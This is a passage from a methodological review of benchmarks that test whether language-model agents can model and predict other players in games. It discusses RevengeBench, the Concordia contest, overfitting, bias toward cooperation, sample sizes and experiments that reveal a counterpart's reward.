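The more recent *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out how an opponent plays. Twelve models had to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker. In each of five rounds, a model saw 20 recorded games and could write up to five opponents to probe the hidden program. It then submitted a program meant to make the same moves.

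Scores ranged from 34% to 72%, where the score is the share of the initial difference in behaviour that the model eliminated, compared with a simple starting program. Probing helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but most of the benefit went to stronger models, which designed more informative probes. These scores count each model's best round, and 16% to 55% of the reconstructions ended worse than they had been earlier, so an agent that had to rely on its latest reconstruction would do somewhat worse.

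The results also depend on a model's tools and how much it reasons. With different coding tools and more reasoning, GPT-5.5 reduced its remaining error from 0.15 to 0.08. A tester should use the same set-up the agent will have in practice.

### How a good score can mislead

The test partners may be too similar to the training partners. The held-out scenarios in the 2023 contest came from the same distribution as the public ones, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect this helped teams to overfit. Several Concordia participants reported much higher scores during development than in the final test. Testers should report both scores, because a small drop means little if the agent did badly to begin with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language-model agents coped with new partners much better than specially trained agents did. But most of the language-model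 agents barely scored in the card game Hanabi, where the trained agents were nearly perfect.

A test can also reward general agreeableness. Suppose 90% of the counterparts in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects, and 10% always defect. With the rewards used earlier, an agent that always cooperates earns 0.8 per round. One that recognises the defectors and stops cooperating with them earns only slightly more, about 0.9. If half the counterparts are defectors, the two agents earn 0 and 0.5. The Concordia contest was vulnerable to this problem because most of its scenarios were designed to reward cooperation, although Smith and colleagues included some uncooperative counterparts. An easy precaution is to give the same test to a program that always cooperates and see how much better the agent does.

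Counterparts that never adapt make the test easier. Rahmani and colleagues' programs don't change between games, and they neither hide their strategy nor react to being probed. Even a bot that retaliates follows a fixed rule. An agent trained against varied counterparts may do well with all of these programs and still be open to extortion by a counterpart that learns how the agent adapts. At least some test counterparts should therefore keep learning during the test.

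Finally, a test with only a few runs can easily rank the worse agent first. For the counterpart that yields 70% of the time, the 90% prediction has a better log loss than the 60% prediction in 38% of tests with ten observations. It takes about 155 observations before the expected difference is twice its standard error. The observations should come from many counterparts, since 155 moves by one driver are little evidence about other drivers.

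The organisers of the 2023 contest raised the number of episodes per scenario from 4 in development to 80 in the final test. Rahmani and colleagues repeated their test five times with one model to see how consistently some programs were harder for it than others. Consistency, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for poker but only 0.07 for the game Halite. A single run can therefore be informative in one game and nearly useless for detailed comparisons in another. *ZSC-Eval* recommends reporting 95% confidence intervals and the range of the middle half of the scores.

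### Changing or revealing a counterpart's reward

Two variations can help explain a poor score. In the first, the tester changes a counterpart's reward but leaves the record of its past behaviour the same. Suppose the agent has seen two counterparts always hunt stag with a partner who also hunted stag. One has the rewards of the original stag hunt and will switch to hare if the agent does. The other has the rewards of Game X and will stay with stag. The agent can't know which is which, so it should be unsure how either would respond if the agent hunted hare. Predicting 50% for each action gives an average log loss of 0.69 over the two counterparts, while predicting the same action for both with 99% confidence gives 2.31. This variation exposes an agent that treats one of many possible reward functions as certain.

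The tester can then tell the agent about the change. If the agent's predictions stay the same, it is probably relying on the counterpart's habits and ignoring the counterpart's incentives.

In the second variation, the tester reveals the counterpart's true reward function to the agent and checks whether the agent's result improves. The four information conditions in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations are an example. Giving the same information to an ordinary planning program also helps.

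| What happens after the reveal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent's predictions and result both improve | It had trouble inferring the reward |
| Its predictions improve but its result doesn't | It has trouble acting on what it knows |
| Neither improves, but the planner's result does | It can't work out behaviour from rewards, or it already knew the reward and didn't use it |
| The planner's result doesn't improve either | The reward makes no difference to the best action in this test |

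If revealing the reward doesn't help, the tester can also reveal the counterpart's policy. Rahmani and colleagues did this in four of their games, where models wrote programs to beat a hidden opponent. The models won least often when they knew only the rules, more often with a reconstruction of the opponent's program, and most often with the real program. Weaker models gained the most, partly because stronger ones found good strategies through repeated play alone. A small improvement may therefore mean the agent was already doing well, so the tester should check the agent's regret before concluding that it can't use the information.
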